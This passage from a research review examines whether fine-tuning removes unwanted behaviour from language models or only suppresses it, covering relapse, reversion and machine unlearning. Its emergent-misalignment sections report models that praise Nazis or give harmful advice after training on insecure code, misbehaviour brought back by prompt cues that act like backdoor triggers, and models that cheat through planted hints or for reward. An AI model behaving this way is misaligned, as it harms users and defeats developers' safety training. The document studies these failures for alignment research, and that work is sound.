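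Networks with little earlier practice at counting b's seem to have taken this shortcut. After fine-tuning they counted a's badly, but deleting 5 to 15 neurons let them count a's again and made them worse at counting b's. A simple classifier could also recover the number of a's from the networks' internal activity. Jain and colleagues call the added part a wrapper, a small change on top of an ability that still works. The effect was clearest when they fine-tuned at a hundredth of the pretraining learning rate. Fine-tuning at a tenth of the pretraining rate could alter more of the original computation.

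The researchers then trained the networks to count a's again. Those with plenty of early practice at both letters recovered within 100 to 1,000 steps, but those that had relied on the shortcut needed about 3,000. A comparison network that could count b's and had to learn to count a's took 4,500, so the old ability saved the shortcut networks only about a third of the training.

Jain and colleagues repeated the test with small language models that wrote children's stories. The models had learned to write plot twists, and further training taught them to stop. One version of this training cut twists to 12 percent of stories, the same rate as a control model that had never seen a twist. Both models were then trained on twists. After 30 steps, 56 percent of the first model's stories had one, against 31 percent of the control's. After 300 steps the figures were 69 and 44 percent, and by 3,000 steps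 the control had caught up.

Because the two models started at the same level and had similar general training, this is good evidence of suppression. The percentages are rough. Nearly all are multiples of one-sixteenth, which suggests that the researchers classified few stories at each point. But the training loss, which measures how badly a model predicts the training text, fell within 30 to 300 steps to a level the control never reached.

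### Reversion towards pretraining

If fine-tuning mostly leaves pretrained abilities in place, further training might tend to bring back pretrained behaviour. Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, argue that it does and call this tendency elasticity. Their theory treats a language model as a way of compressing text, because a model that predicts text well can also encode it in fewer bits. They prove, under simplifying assumptions, that a small amount of new data worsens the model's fit to each older data set in inverse proportion to its size:

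size of the data set × loss of fit ≈ the same for every data set

According to Ji and colleagues' theorem, if the pretraining data are 1,000 times as large as the safety data, the model's fit to the safety data deteriorates about 1,000 times as fast as its fit to the pretraining data. They compare this to two springs joined end to end, where the same pull stretches the weaker one further. The theorem assumes that the model compressed all the data together, but developers train on one data set after another, so the theorem can't establish that real models revert.

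Ji and colleagues saved copies of a model at successive points during supervised fine-tuning. They then trained an earlier copy on a later copy's answers (forward), and the later copy on the earlier one's answers (backward). Training backward produced a lower loss than training forward in all 27 comparisons. The gap was sometimes tiny (0.1719 against 0.1721) and at its widest was 0.2268 against 0.3229. They conclude that fine-tuning is easier to reverse than to carry out, but the loss could also be lower because the earlier copy's answers were more predictable.

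In another experiment, models trained first on 1,000 to 10,000 examples of wanted behaviour, either safe answers or positive film reviews, and then on 100 to 2,000 examples of the opposite. The scores of models given more examples of the wanted behaviour started higher, fell faster and ended lower. The higher starting scores might explain the faster fall, but the lower final scores are harder to explain that way. The early fall was also steeper in larger models, up to 7 billion parameters, and in models pretrained on more text.

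A model's score can fall because the model is moving back towards its pretrained state or because it is just getting worse, and the score alone doesn't show which. Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, measured models' distance from their pretrained state. They fine-tuned two safety-trained models on 3,000 harmless examples, chosen in different ways from a set of 15,000. With the largest-gradient examples, which push the parameters to change most, the share of harmful requests that succeeded against Qwen-2.5-7B rose from 2.1 to 18.4 percent. With medium-gradient examples, it rose only to 5.8 percent.

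The large-gradient examples also left the model's predictions closer to the pretrained model's (a divergence of 0.14, against 0.18 for the middling ones) and further from the safety-trained model's. The other model, Llama-3.1-8B, showed the same pattern. This supports reversion, but many of the large-gradient examples required very short answers, and the models usually gave long ones, so the difference in format may explain part of the damage. Bach and colleagues also looked for gradients pointing back towards the pretrained parameters, but found only modest signs of this in the last layer and none in the middle layers. They call that evidence preliminary.

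### A driving force and a rebound force

In *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, Huang, Chen and Dong (2026) derive an equation for how quickly fine-tuning changes behaviour. They define an alignment score, S, as the probability that the model gives an acceptable answer, averaged over prompts. Researchers choose what counts as acceptable, so the same equation can cover safe answers, positive film reviews or even harmful advice.

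The simplest case is a model that answers with a single token. Let aᵢ be the probability of token i among the model's acceptable answers, bᵢ its probability among the unacceptable ones, and pᵢ its share of the training data. With learning rate η, one step of supervised fine-tuning changes the score by

ΔS = η S(1 − S) × (driving force + rebound force)

where

driving force = Σ pᵢ(aᵢ − bᵢ)

rebound force = (1 − S) Σ bᵢ² − S Σ aᵢ²

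This form assumes an identity kernel, so updating one token's preference number doesn't change those of other tokens.

The driving force comes from the data and is positive when the training answers look more like the model's acceptable answers than its unacceptable ones. The rebound force depends only on what the model currently does. Each sum of squares measures how narrow the model's answers are. It equals 1 if the model always gives the same answer of that kind, and 0.1 if it has ten equally likely ones.

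The table shows the rebound force alone, for a model that has two equally likely unacceptable answers.

| Score S | Acceptable answers | Rebound force | Change in S, divided by η |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | One stock answer | −0.85 | −0.077 |
| 0.9 | Ten equally likely answers | −0.04 | −0.004 |
| 0.1 | One stock answer | +0.35 | +0.032 |
| 0.1 | Ten equally likely answers | +0.44 | +0.040 |

When the score is 0.9, it falls about 20 times as fast for a model with one stock answer as for a model with ten. When the score is 0.1, the force pushes it up instead.

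Each step of supervised fine-tuning raises the preference number of every answer in proportion to the answer's share of the training data, and lowers it in proportion to the answer's current probability. The rebound force is the effect of this lowering on S. It acts only during training, and if the training data matched the model's own output exactly, the raising and lowering would cancel.

The rebound force has no built-in link to the pretrained model, despite its name. If acceptable and unacceptable answers are equally narrow, the force vanishes at a score of 0.5, whatever the score was before fine-tuning. So the equation helps to explain why a model that has settled on a few answers is easy to move, but something else must cause it to return to its pretrained level specifically. The factor S(1 − S) also slows any change near 0 and 1, much as an agent that was nearly certain to press its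 lever was slow to stop. With one stock answer, the rebound at a score of 0.99 is about an eighth of the rebound at 0.9.

For longer answers, Huang and colleagues sum the forces over every token. They also replace the identity kernel with one that measures how much training on one piece of text changes the model's predictions about another. The derivation assumes this kernel stays roughly stable, which is more plausible for short fine-tuning runs than for pretraining.

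### Reversal in both directions

To test their account, Huang and colleagues took three pretrained models with 2 to 8 billion parameters and first taught them to follow general instructions. They then ran up to three stages of supervised fine-tuning, drawing on 8,192 examples for each:

1. In the forward stage, the model trained on one kind of behaviour, such as safe answers to harmful requests.
2. In the reverse stage, it trained on the opposite.
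3. In the re-exposure stage, it trained on the first kind again.

The researchers did this with safe and unsafe answers, bad and good advice, and positive and negative film reviews. They used automatic judges to estimate S.

During the reverse stage, scores quickly returned to where they had started, however long the forward stage had lasted. Similarly, training on bad advice had made the misaligned models misbehave more widely, but a few steps of training on good advice removed most of the misbehaviour.

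The equation explains this because it treats acceptable and unacceptable answers alike, and swapping the labels only changes the sign of the forces. A model that has learned to give bad advice has concentrated its probability on that advice, so further training reduces it most. Elasticity predicts the same result because the bad-advice data set was tiny compared with the pretraining data. The reversals therefore don't distinguish between the two explanations. They are also weak evidence that earlier behaviour had survived, because the reverse stage explicitly taught the opposite behaviour.

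The equation also makes a more specific prediction about the effect of narrowness. Huang and colleagues trained models to refuse harmful requests using one fixed sentence, ten stock sentences, ordinary varied refusals, or refusals rewritten in ten styles. The less varied the refusals, the lower the models' safety scores and the faster those scores fell afterwards, even among models compared at the same score. This fits the prediction, although varied refusals may also have taught the models more about which requests to refuse.

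The order was the same when the later training used general instructions instead of unsafe answers. Huang and colleagues treat those instructions as unrelated to safety, which would mean that any loss of safety comes mainly from the rebound force. But the instructions came from the data set the models had trained on just before learning to refuse, so the later training was partly a return to earlier training.

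### Faster relearning from the same score

The third stage tested whether any effect of the first stage had survived the second. A model that starts with a higher score would reach the target sooner, so the researchers matched the starting points. They checked each model every 128 steps during the reverse stage, then checked every step around the point where its score approached the original level. They chose a copy within 0.005 of that level for safety and film reviews, and within 0.03 for bad advice, which they measured with only 44 prompts.

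Huang and colleagues found that models that had spent longer in the forward stage relearned faster, although all started the third stage with nearly the same score. This held for every kind of behaviour and every model they tested. Misaligned models that had returned to normal could become misaligned again within a few steps. The researchers call the effect rehearsal priming, and it is a form of savings.

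Two models can have the same S in the equation but divide probability differently among the answers within each group. Suppose S is 0.1 in both models, each has two equally likely unacceptable answers, and the training data contain a single acceptable answer. In a new model, that answer and nine others each have 10 percent of the probability given to acceptable answers. In a model that was trained on it before, that answer has 60 percent, and the other nine share the rest. The driving force is then 0.1 in the first model and 0.6 in the second. Adding the rebound force brings the totals to 0.54 and 1.01, so the second model initially improves almost twice as fast.

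The researchers found a trace of this kind in Gemma-2-2B. At matched safety scores, they measured the geometric mean probability that the model gave to each token of the safe answers from the first stage. In one run, this was 25 percent in the original model, 32 percent after a first stage of 128 steps, and 35 percent after one of 1,024 steps. For positive film reviews, the probability rose much less, from 5.0 to about 5.6 percent. For bad advice, it stayed above the original level but did not rise steadily with longer training. A pull towards pretraining doesn't by itself explain why the length of the first stage matters.

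The original model is a weak control because it had been through neither the forward nor the reverse stage. The reverse stage used text on the same subjects, such as other film reviews, and could have raised these probabilities. The re-exposure data also came from the same source as the forward data, so the models may have relearned quickly partly because they had already been trained on its style. A better control would be a model trained first on neutral answers in that style, then put through the same reverse stage.

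Huang and colleagues say their experiments are consistent with the equation. They did not measure the two forces, which depend on the probabilities of far too many possible answers to calculate. They used only supervised fine-tuning and fairly small models, and it is unclear whether the equation holds at the scale of commercial training. The faster relearning is well supported in these settings, but the explanation is less certain.

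### The same drift in an untreated model

Behaviour may also get worse during later training for reasons unrelated to its history. Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026), in *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*, checked for this with a model that had never had the corrective training. They studied how often a hint such as "I believe the answer is B" makes a model abandon a correct answer. Consistency training reduces this by teaching the model to respond the same way with and without the hint. They compared four versions of this training, which match the model's output text, internal activations, attention patterns or how often it gives the hinted answer.

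They then fine-tuned every model for 125 steps on harmless instructions. They calculated relapse as the share of the improvement that each model lost:

relapse = (rate after − rate before) ÷ (untreated model's original rate − rate before)

The corrected figure subtracts the untreated model's own rise from the top of the fraction.

| Model and training | Followed a wrong hint before | After | Relapse | Corrected relapse |
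|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, untreated | 49.0% | 58.9% | | |
| Output text | 11.6% | 18.5% | 19% | −8% |
| Activations | 24.1% | 33.0% | 36% | −4% |
| Attention | 25.7% | 36.3% | 45% | 3% |
| Answer rates | 9.1% | 19.9% | 27% | 2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, untreated | 55.5% | 69.9% | | |
| Output text | 35.0% | 49.2% | 67% | −7% |
| Activations | 23.6% | 43.4% | 62% | 16% |
| Attention | 27.4% | 42.7% | 54% | 3% |
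| Answer rates | 4.2% | 19.2% | 29% | 1% |

Most of the apparent relapse disappears when the treated models are compared with untreated ones, which also followed wrong hints more often after the same fine-tuning. Without that comparison, up to two-thirds of the improvement would have seemed lost. The largest corrected figure was 16 percent, from three runs, with a 95 percent interval from −2 to 35 percent.

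The correction assumes that the fine-tuning adds the same number of percentage points to every model, whether it starts at 4 percent or 55 percent. If the fine-tuning instead multiplies every model's odds by the same factor, the conclusion changes for one method. In the Llama model trained to match answer rates, the odds of following a wrong hint rose more than fivefold, while in the untreated model they less than doubled. Models trained with some of the methods also worsened more than the untreated model on kinds of hint that weren't in their training. Gupta and colleagues hadn't planned the correction and describe it as exploratory. The results cast doubt on most of the apparent relapse, but they don't rule out a real relapse.

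The old mechanism had survived in these models. Earlier work had identified a small group of attention heads (the parts of a network that move information between tokens) that carry a hint to the answer. After consistency training, resetting those heads to the values they had without a hint corrected 60 to 91 percent of the errors that hints still caused, whereas resetting random heads corrected at most 12 percent. For two of the four methods, most of the improvement came from changes in earlier layers. This resembles the thin layer that Jain and colleagues found and suggests that an old mechanism can stay intact without making the behaviour especially likely to return.

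Comparing a model with an untreated one can also confirm a relapse. In *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?*, Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026) removed a behaviour by editing models' weights and found that it partly returned after ordinary fine-tuning. The fine-tuning barely changed unedited models and left the edit itself almost intact.

### Training a model to recover partway through

Most of these experiments used supervised fine-tuning to remove a behaviour, but reinforcement learning might remove it more durably. *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably* (He, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared the two methods on models deliberately trained to misbehave. Some models learned to cheat on multiple-choice questions by following a planted hint. Others, trained on insecure code, gave harmful answers to all sorts of questions.

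Before correction, the hint caused GPT-OSS-20B to give up a correct answer 70 percent of the time. Supervised fine-tuning on honest answers cut this to 5.9 percent, and reinforcement learning with group relative policy optimisation, which rewarded correct answers, cut it to 6.6 percent. On the smaller Qwen3-4B, supervised fine-tuning reduced the rate from 72 to 3.9 percent, but reinforcement learning alone left it at 75 percent and lowered the model's accuracy. Reinforcement learning after a short period of supervised training brought the rate down to 1.3 percent. This fits the earlier point that group relative policy optimisation learns nothing when all the answers in a group are equally bad.

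He and colleagues suspected that ordinary training mainly changes how an answer begins, so a model that starts to misbehave has never learned to stop. Their method saves examples of the old misbehaviour, cuts each one off at a random point, and has the model continue from there. It rewards the model for recovering and mixes these attempts with ordinary ones. It cut cheating to 2.0 percent in the larger model and 1.6 percent in the smaller one. The method activates the old behaviour during retraining, as the experiments on recalled memories suggested doing, but the reason it might work has nothing to do with unstable memories.

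The researchers then trained the corrected models again, either on the data that had caused the misbehaviour or on 6,000 unrelated reasoning examples. Misbehaviour that supervised fine-tuning had suppressed often returned easily. In most settings it returned least often with the new method, whose advantage was clearest for the models that misbehaved on all sorts of questions. The exception was Qwen3-4B with the planted hint, where supervised fine-tuning held up better under heavy retraining on the original data. In that case the developers knew exactly what triggered the cheating and could write correct answers for it, which they could not do when the misbehaviour had no particular trigger.

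## Misbehaviour that returns when prompts resemble the original training

A fine-tuned model may misbehave again without further training if a prompt resembles the data that first taught it to misbehave. The main evidence comes from emergent misalignment, in which training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it misbehave broadly. For example, models that learn to write code with hidden security flaws may also praise Nazis or give dangerous medical advice.

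Developers have several remedies for this misbehaviour. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) tests whether three of them remove it or only hide it. The paper calls misalignment conditional if it appears only when a prompt contains cues from the training data.

### Insecure code followed by harmless chat

The first remedy is further training on good behaviour. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code, then on 100, 1,000 or 10,000 harmless conversations. They asked each model eight open questions, such as "How do I make a quick buck?", sampled 100 answers to each, and had language models judge the answers. In a second version of the test, they asked the same questions but used a system prompt to tell the model to format its answer as a Python string, as if it were completing code.

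After 10,000 harmless conversations, the models gave almost no misaligned answers to the ordinary questions. Misaligned answers were still rare with the coding format, at 0.41 percent, but about ten times as common as with the ordinary questions. GPT-4o without any of this fine-tuning gave no misaligned answers in that format.

The tenfold ratio is very uncertain. The three training runs gave at most 2,400 answers in each condition, so 0.41 percent is about ten answers and a tenth of that is one. The difference itself is better supported, because it also appeared in GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3.1, with a second source of harmless conversations, and with other coding formats. In DeepSeek-V3.1, some misbehaviour remained after about 43,000 conversations.

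Still, training on harmless chat removed most of the misbehaviour, even when the prompt's format was unlike the chat. GPT-4o models whose training data was 90 percent insecure code gave misaligned answers 25 percent of the time under the same coding prompt.

The form of the harmless data can affect how well such training seems to work. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-14B on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again. Just 40 safe examples sharply reduced misbehaviour, and it stayed low when the risky training resumed. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When they matched the lengths, the rapid improvement largely disappeared, and the second round of risky advice made the model misbehave again. This is a reason for caution about other quick reversals, including those that Huang and colleagues found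 after a few steps of training on good advice.

### Harmful and harmless data in one training set

Dubiński and colleagues found a much larger effect when they mixed the insecure code and the harmless chat in one training set. When 20 percent of the mixture was insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 22.3 percent of the time under the coding prompt, and GPT-4.1 31.2 percent. Even 5 percent insecure code led to some misbehaviour in the coding format. On ordinary questions, GPT-4o's rate stayed below 0.4 percent in every mixture up to 90 percent insecure code.

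These results suggest that fine-tuning changes both how a model generally behaves and how it responds to particular cues, and that the remedies mainly reduce the general change. The two experiments probably gave such different results because of the order of training. In the mixture, the model saw insecure code alongside harmless chat until training ended, so behaving badly only when coding fitted the data best. When the harmless chat came last, the model saw no more insecure code to maintain the link between coding and bad behaviour.

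A smaller experiment used training data in which every fish or seafood recipe contained a poisonous ingredient and every other recipe was safe. When 20 percent of the recipes were poisonous, GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to a user who was bored on a road trip, but 8.7 percent of its answers were misaligned when the user was bored on a fishing trip. When asked how to make a quick buck "in the maritime industry", it gave misaligned answers 4.3 percent of the time, compared with zero when the question didn't mention that industry. The misbehaviour was less confined to fish and the sea in GPT-4.1, which also gave misaligned answers to some unrelated questions.

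### Prompts that ask for the bad behaviour during training

The third remedy, inoculation prompting, adds to the training data an instruction that asks for the unwanted behaviour or makes it acceptable. Developers leave the instruction out when people use the model. They aim to tie the behaviour to the instruction so that the behaviour doesn't spread.

Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code with the system prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant". The resulting models misbehaved under that prompt and under harmless ones such as "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI". The harmless prompts did not cause misbehaviour in the original GPT-4.1 or in models trained on secure code, so the insecure training must have contributed.

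Some prompts triggered the trained behaviour even though they meant the opposite of the training instruction. In one experiment, models learned to answer personal questions as Hitler would when given the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". Without a system prompt, most of them rarely or never gave their name as Hitler, but with the original instruction they nearly always did. They also did so at substantial rates when told "Never adopt any unexpected characters", which suggests that shared wording mattered more than meaning. Triggers are not always this broad, since a much narrower range of prompts worked when the training instruction was about well-known people of the 20th century.

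*Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) reports similar leakage with an invented word in place of an ordinary instruction. After the model had trained on risky advice, cues that resembled the training prompt raised its rate of misalignment. Before that training, the rate was equally low for all the test prompts. A model's internal activity may help predict which prompts will act as triggers. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) found that prompts that brought back more of the suppressed behaviour also produced internal activity closer to the training prompt's.

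Training a model on its own outputs helped in some cases. Dubiński and colleagues used an inoculation prompt while training two copies of GPT-4.1 to give obviously wrong answers to trivia questions. One copy learned from GPT-4.1's own wrong answers and the other from Qwen3-32B's. When they restored the prompt, the copy trained on GPT-4.1's answers gave misaligned replies to the eight open questions 11.6 percent of the time, compared with 21.6 percent for the copy trained on Qwen3-32B's. Prompts with similar wording no longer affected the copy trained on GPT-4.1's answers. In a related experiment, training on a model's own outputs worked for DeepSeek-V3.1 but not for Qwen3-32B.

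Including reasoning in the training data also helped. Under the restored prompt, DeepSeek-V3.1 misbehaved 18.4 percent of the time after training on answers that Qwen3-32B had written without reasoning, and 3.1 percent of the time when the training data included Qwen's reasoning. The rate was 6.3 percent when Qwen reasoned before answering but the researchers deleted the reasoning from the training data, so most of the improvement did not depend on the content of the reasoning. The empty markers left in its place may have helped, or Qwen may have answered differently after reasoning.

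### How closely this matches renewal

These results resemble renewal in animals, with the format of the prompt corresponding to the box in which a rat learns. The table compares a typical renewal experiment with the one in which training on harmless chat followed training on insecure code.

| Part of the experiment | Renewal in a rat | Fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Original learning | In box A, a tone comes before a shock | Coding requests come with insecure code |
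| Later training | In box B, the same tone comes without a shock | Ordinary chat comes with harmless answers |
| Test | The tone plays in box A again | New questions arrive in a coding format |
| Response measured | Fear, which the shocks produced directly | Broad misbehaviour that was not in the training data |
| Learning during the test | Possible, because the tone comes without a shock | None, because the model's weights are fixed |

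The mixed-data experiments resemble one in which a rat alternates between a box where the tone brings a shock and a box where it doesn't. If the rat is later afraid only in the first box, it has learned what the experimenter taught it, and no lost fear has returned. These experiments therefore don't test renewal, and the rate to compare with renewal is 0.41 percent, not 22.3 percent.

Larger effects may occur in more realistic training. MacDiarmid and colleagues reported in 2025 on a model that had learned to cheat for reward. Safety training removed its misbehaviour in chat-like tests, but up to 70 percent of the misbehaviour remained in tests where the model carried out tasks as an agent. That order of training does match renewal.

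The fine-tuning experiments tested the same model with and without the coding format, which shows the format's effect. They also tested the original GPT-4o, which shows that the format alone does not cause misbehaviour. A related experiment controlled for the content of the code. Models trained on insecure code that users had requested for teaching gave misaligned answers 7.1 percent of the time when a question mentioned preparing a class, whereas models trained on secure code gave almost none.

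The experiment with harmless chat lacks two comparisons that animal researchers would want. One is later training in the original context, which here would mean training on coding requests answered with secure code. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) describes a method of this kind for inoculated models. It restores the inoculation prompt and trains the model to answer as it would without that prompt. The other is a test in a format that resembles neither the code nor the chat, comparable to the third box in which rats can show renewal. The alternative formats that Dubiński and colleagues tried after harmless chat were all related to code, so their results can't show whether an unfamiliar format would have the same effect.

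The comparison is also inexact because the later training differs. A rat in box B hears the same tone and learns that no shock follows. The model trains on good answers to different requests, which is more like teaching the rat something else in another box. The box is also separate from the tone, whereas a model receives its context, instructions and question as one piece of text. Changing the format may therefore change both the setting and how the model processes the question.

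### Inferring the task from the prompt

An earlier paper, *Understanding Catastrophic Forgetting in Language Models via Implicit Inference* (Kotha, Springer and Raghunathan, 2024), offers a possible mechanism. It proposes that a model implicitly infers which task a prompt presents, and that fine-tuning biases this inference towards the tasks in the fine-tuning data. An ability can then seem lost because the model infers the wrong task.

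They tested the idea by translating prompts into other languages. Because most fine-tuning data are in English, a translated prompt looks less like that data but still requires the same ability. Translation restored some reasoning ability that models had lost when fine-tuned on code. It also brought back harmful content that safety training had suppressed in chatbots such as ChatGPT.

A simple way to write the account is

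P(bad answer | prompt) = the sum, over tasks, of P(task | prompt) × P(bad answer | task)

Suppose there are only two tasks, a bad one in which the model always gives a bad answer and another in which it never does. The rate of bad answers then equals the probability of the bad task. A coding format should multiply the odds of the bad task by some factor, and this factor should stay the same if later harmless training only makes the bad task less likely overall. The table applies this idea to GPT-4o.

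| Training | Misaligned, ordinary prompt | Misaligned, coding cues | Increase in the odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure code only | 20% | 65% | About 7 times |
| Insecure code, then harmless chat | About 0.04% | 0.41% | About 10 times |
| Mixture with 20% insecure code | Below 0.4% | 22.3% | At least 70 times |

The first two factors are similar, as the account predicts if harmless chat mainly lowered the overall odds of the bad task. The third is much larger, which suggests that the mixture taught the model to rely more on the format. But the first row comes from earlier experiments with different coding prompts, and the second compares only about ten answers with one. Harmless training might instead have made bad answers rarer within the bad task. If so, the coding format would have raised the rate by a factor of about 3, as it did before that training, and there is too little data to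 rule this out.

The unexpected triggers are compatible with task inference only if models recognise tasks partly by superficial wording. Otherwise, a prompt that forbids unexpected characters should not bring one back. *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026) describes the opposite error, in which models can learn a good behaviour but apply it too widely. The researchers fine-tuned models on answers that were all appropriate in their original context. In a related context where the same behaviour was wrong, misalignment on questions of gender equality rose from 0.6–3.4 percent to 29.2–51.1 percent, depending on the model.

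Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, report a harder test of the task-inference account. They trained a model on passages in English and French, then fine-tuned it only on English. It almost stopped producing French within 100 steps. It also quickly became worse at predicting French text, even after a French passage, though its ability to use French text to predict the English that followed lasted longer. If fine-tuning had only changed which language the model inferred, the French passage should have made the task clear and restored its predictions. Task inference could still explain the result if the bias towards English had become too strong for the passage to overcome, but the account is then difficult to refute without a separate measure of the inferred task.

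Luo and colleagues suggest that the recoveries Kotha and colleagues found happen during an interval when fine-tuning has changed a model's behaviour but has hardly changed the internal representations that supported the old behaviour. They studied this interval in small models trained on an artificial grammar. The models first learned six ways to expand each symbol, then trained on data that used only three of them. The models soon stopped using the omitted expansions, but continued to represent them correctly for orders of magnitude more training steps.

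The two changes also depended differently on the learning rate, η:

time to suppress the behaviour ∝ 1/η

time to lose the representation ∝ 1/η²

Training data that consistently favour the new behaviour push the parameters in the same direction at each step, so the movement after t steps grows as ηt, where η is the learning rate. Random differences between batches push them in varying directions, so that movement grows only as η√t. Luo and colleagues attribute the eventual loss of the representations behind the old behaviour to this random drift. With a tenth of the learning rate, suppressing the old behaviour takes ten times as long, but losing the representations takes a hundred times as long. A lower learning rate would therefore leave a longer interval in which the model no longer shows the old behaviour but retains the representations that supported it. This fits the earlier finding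 by Jain and colleagues that old abilities survived most clearly after fine-tuning at a low learning rate.

The artificial grammar provides the strongest evidence for this separation. Similar tests on code-writing models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters showed it only in limited cases. The main experiments also removed rules or a language without teaching a conflicting behaviour, so the times may differ when developers train a model to replace bad behaviour with good.

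### Character training that stays narrow

Anthropic has reported a similar problem in training its own models. Jack Lindsey, of the team that studies what happens inside models, wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

Misbehaviour that appears when prompts resemble the original training may never have been suppressed. If character training never affected what Claude does in some setting, a test there would only reveal behaviour that had been present all along. Some training does carry over to other settings, as Anthropic found when it taught Claude to give ethical advice.

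Wider testing helps, but Dubiński and colleagues point out that a tester who doesn't know what was in the harmful data is unlikely to guess the right cue. Reading a model's written reasoning may also reveal less than before because, according to Lindsey, Claude Mythos 5.2 can solve more problems without writing its reasoning down. His team is therefore working on ways to inspect a model's internal activity directly. If that activity reliably shows when a prompt resembles harmful training, developers could use it to look for triggers before users find them.

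## Unlearned knowledge that returns during later training

Machine unlearning is meant to remove the influence of chosen data from a trained model without training a new one from scratch. Developers might use it when someone asks them to delete personal data, or when a model has learned something dangerous. They choose a forget set of material the model should lose, and usually a retain set of material it should keep. Most methods then fine-tune the model to do badly on the forget set and well on the retain set.

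Unlearning changes a language model's policy directly and involves no evaluator. Many unlearning experiments use image classifiers, which have neither value estimates nor habits. They still help answer the wider question of whether training that removes something from a network's output also removes it from the network.

The best comparison for an unlearned model is a model retrained from scratch without the forget set. *FIT to Forget* (2026) distinguishes exact unlearning, which would produce an equivalent model, from approximate unlearning, which only aims for similar behaviour. Hu, Kale and colleagues (2025), who built the unlearning benchmark BLUR, regard the retrained model as the gold standard, but note that retraining a large language model is expensive and that the original data may be unavailable. *FIT to Forget* avoids these problems by training one copy of a model on two invented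 data sets and another copy on only the set to be kept.

It is hard to tell what score an unlearned model should get, or how much later training should raise it, without a comparison model retrained from scratch without the deleted facts. *When Forgotten Facts Return* (2026) studies models of knowledge graphs, which are networks of linked facts. After further training, even the retrained model recovered some of the deleted facts, presumably by inferring them from related ones. A rise in the unlearned model's score is therefore evidence that the original learning survived only if it exceeds the retrained model's rise.

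### Later removals that undo earlier ones

Requests to delete data usually arrive one after another. In continual unlearning, developers handle each request by modifying the already modified model from the previous request. Park, Shin and Woo (2026), in *Robust Continual Unlearning against Knowledge Erosion and Forgetting Reversal*, tested this on classifiers that recognised 100 kinds of object (CIFAR-100) or the faces of 100 people (VGGFace2). They removed three classes in each of three rounds and checked whether the models began to recognise classes removed in earlier rounds again.

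The table shows accuracy on new pictures of the first three classes, averaged over three runs. NegGrad trains the model to make larger errors on the forget set. SalUn gives the pictures in the forget set random labels and changes only the weights most relevant to them. Boundary shrinking gives each of those pictures the nearest wrong label. SCRUB moves the model away from its original answers on the forget set and keeps it close to them elsewhere. SAFER is Park and colleagues' method.

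| Method | Objects, after their removal | Objects, after the next removal | Faces, after their removal | Faces, after the next removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained model | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| SCRUB | 1.3% | 2.0% | 2.3% | 2.4% |
| SalUn | 1.3% | 16.1% | 0.7% | 37.8% |
| Boundary shrinking | 12.9% | 45.3% | 14.3% | 27.4% |
| NegGrad | 16.3% | 68.8% | 36.3% | 92.4% |
| SAFER | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

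With NegGrad, the second removal almost completely undid the first for faces, since the model was only 89.5 percent accurate at recognising the people it was meant to keep. SalUn is more worrying because its first removal had looked successful. A method can also prevent removed knowledge from returning by ruining the model. After one method weakened the weights most important to the forget set, the model never recognised the removed faces again, but its accuracy on the remaining people fell from 85 to 2 percent over the three rounds.

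Park and colleagues explain the return with a margin:

margin = score for the original class − highest score for any other class

Suppose that after unlearning, a picture scores 4 for its original class and 5 for another. The margin is −1, so the model misclassifies the picture. If the next round of training lowers the highest competing score to 3.5, the margin becomes +0.5 and the model recognises the picture again, despite no new training on that class. SAFER guards against this by training forgotten pictures towards random mixtures of the retained classes, which makes the margin clearly negative. It also keeps pictures of each retained class close together in the network's internal representation. SAFER's success is consistent with this explanation, but a large negative margin would also protect against most other causes of a return.

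A third experiment shows why unlearned models need to be compared with retrained ones. The classifier sorted photographs into eight age groups, and the researchers removed 20 people at a time. A model can often guess the age of someone it was never trained on, and the retrained models were right about 62 to 67 percent of the time on people removed in earlier rounds. SalUn's accuracy on removed people rose from 21 to 28 and then 52 percent. The model had learned to misclassify these people, so the increase brought its accuracy closer to that of the retrained models and does not show that knowledge returned. SAFER's accuracy rose from 72 to 76 and then 79 percent, further above the retrained models, so some memory of those people may have survived. Both the SAFER and the retrained figures varied by several points between runs.

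Lin, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *CATA*, found a similar return in CLIP, a model that matches pictures with text. They had it forget five classes of photograph, one per request. For each request, they fine-tuned the original model on the class to be forgotten and then reversed the resulting change:

τ = −(θ_f − θ₀)

Here θ₀ stands for the original parameters and θ_f for the parameters after fine-tuning. The researchers combined the vectors τ from all requests so far and added the result to the original model.

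The CATA paper attributes the return to unlearning requests that push the same parameter in opposite directions. If one request would lower a parameter by 0.6 and another would raise it by 0.4, averaging them lowers it by only 0.1, and the first request loses most of its effect on that parameter. CATA adds up the changes in each direction and keeps only those in the direction with the larger total. In this example, the parameter falls by the full 0.6 before CATA applies the scaling factor it uses for every change.

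The original model recognised the first class 64 percent of the time. With plain averaging, this dropped to zero after the first request but rose to 16 percent after the fifth. With CATA it stayed at zero. All the class accuracies are multiples of 2 percent, which suggests that each class had 50 pictures and that 16 percent is about eight of them.

Averaging also dilutes each request's effect, so cancellation may not be the whole explanation. A parameter that matters to only one request would change by 0.6 at first but by 0.12 once the average covers five requests. With plain averaging, the model still recognised the fifth class 34 percent of the time immediately after its removal, before any later request could interfere. CATA's rule prevents both cancellation and dilution, so its success doesn't show which one caused the return.

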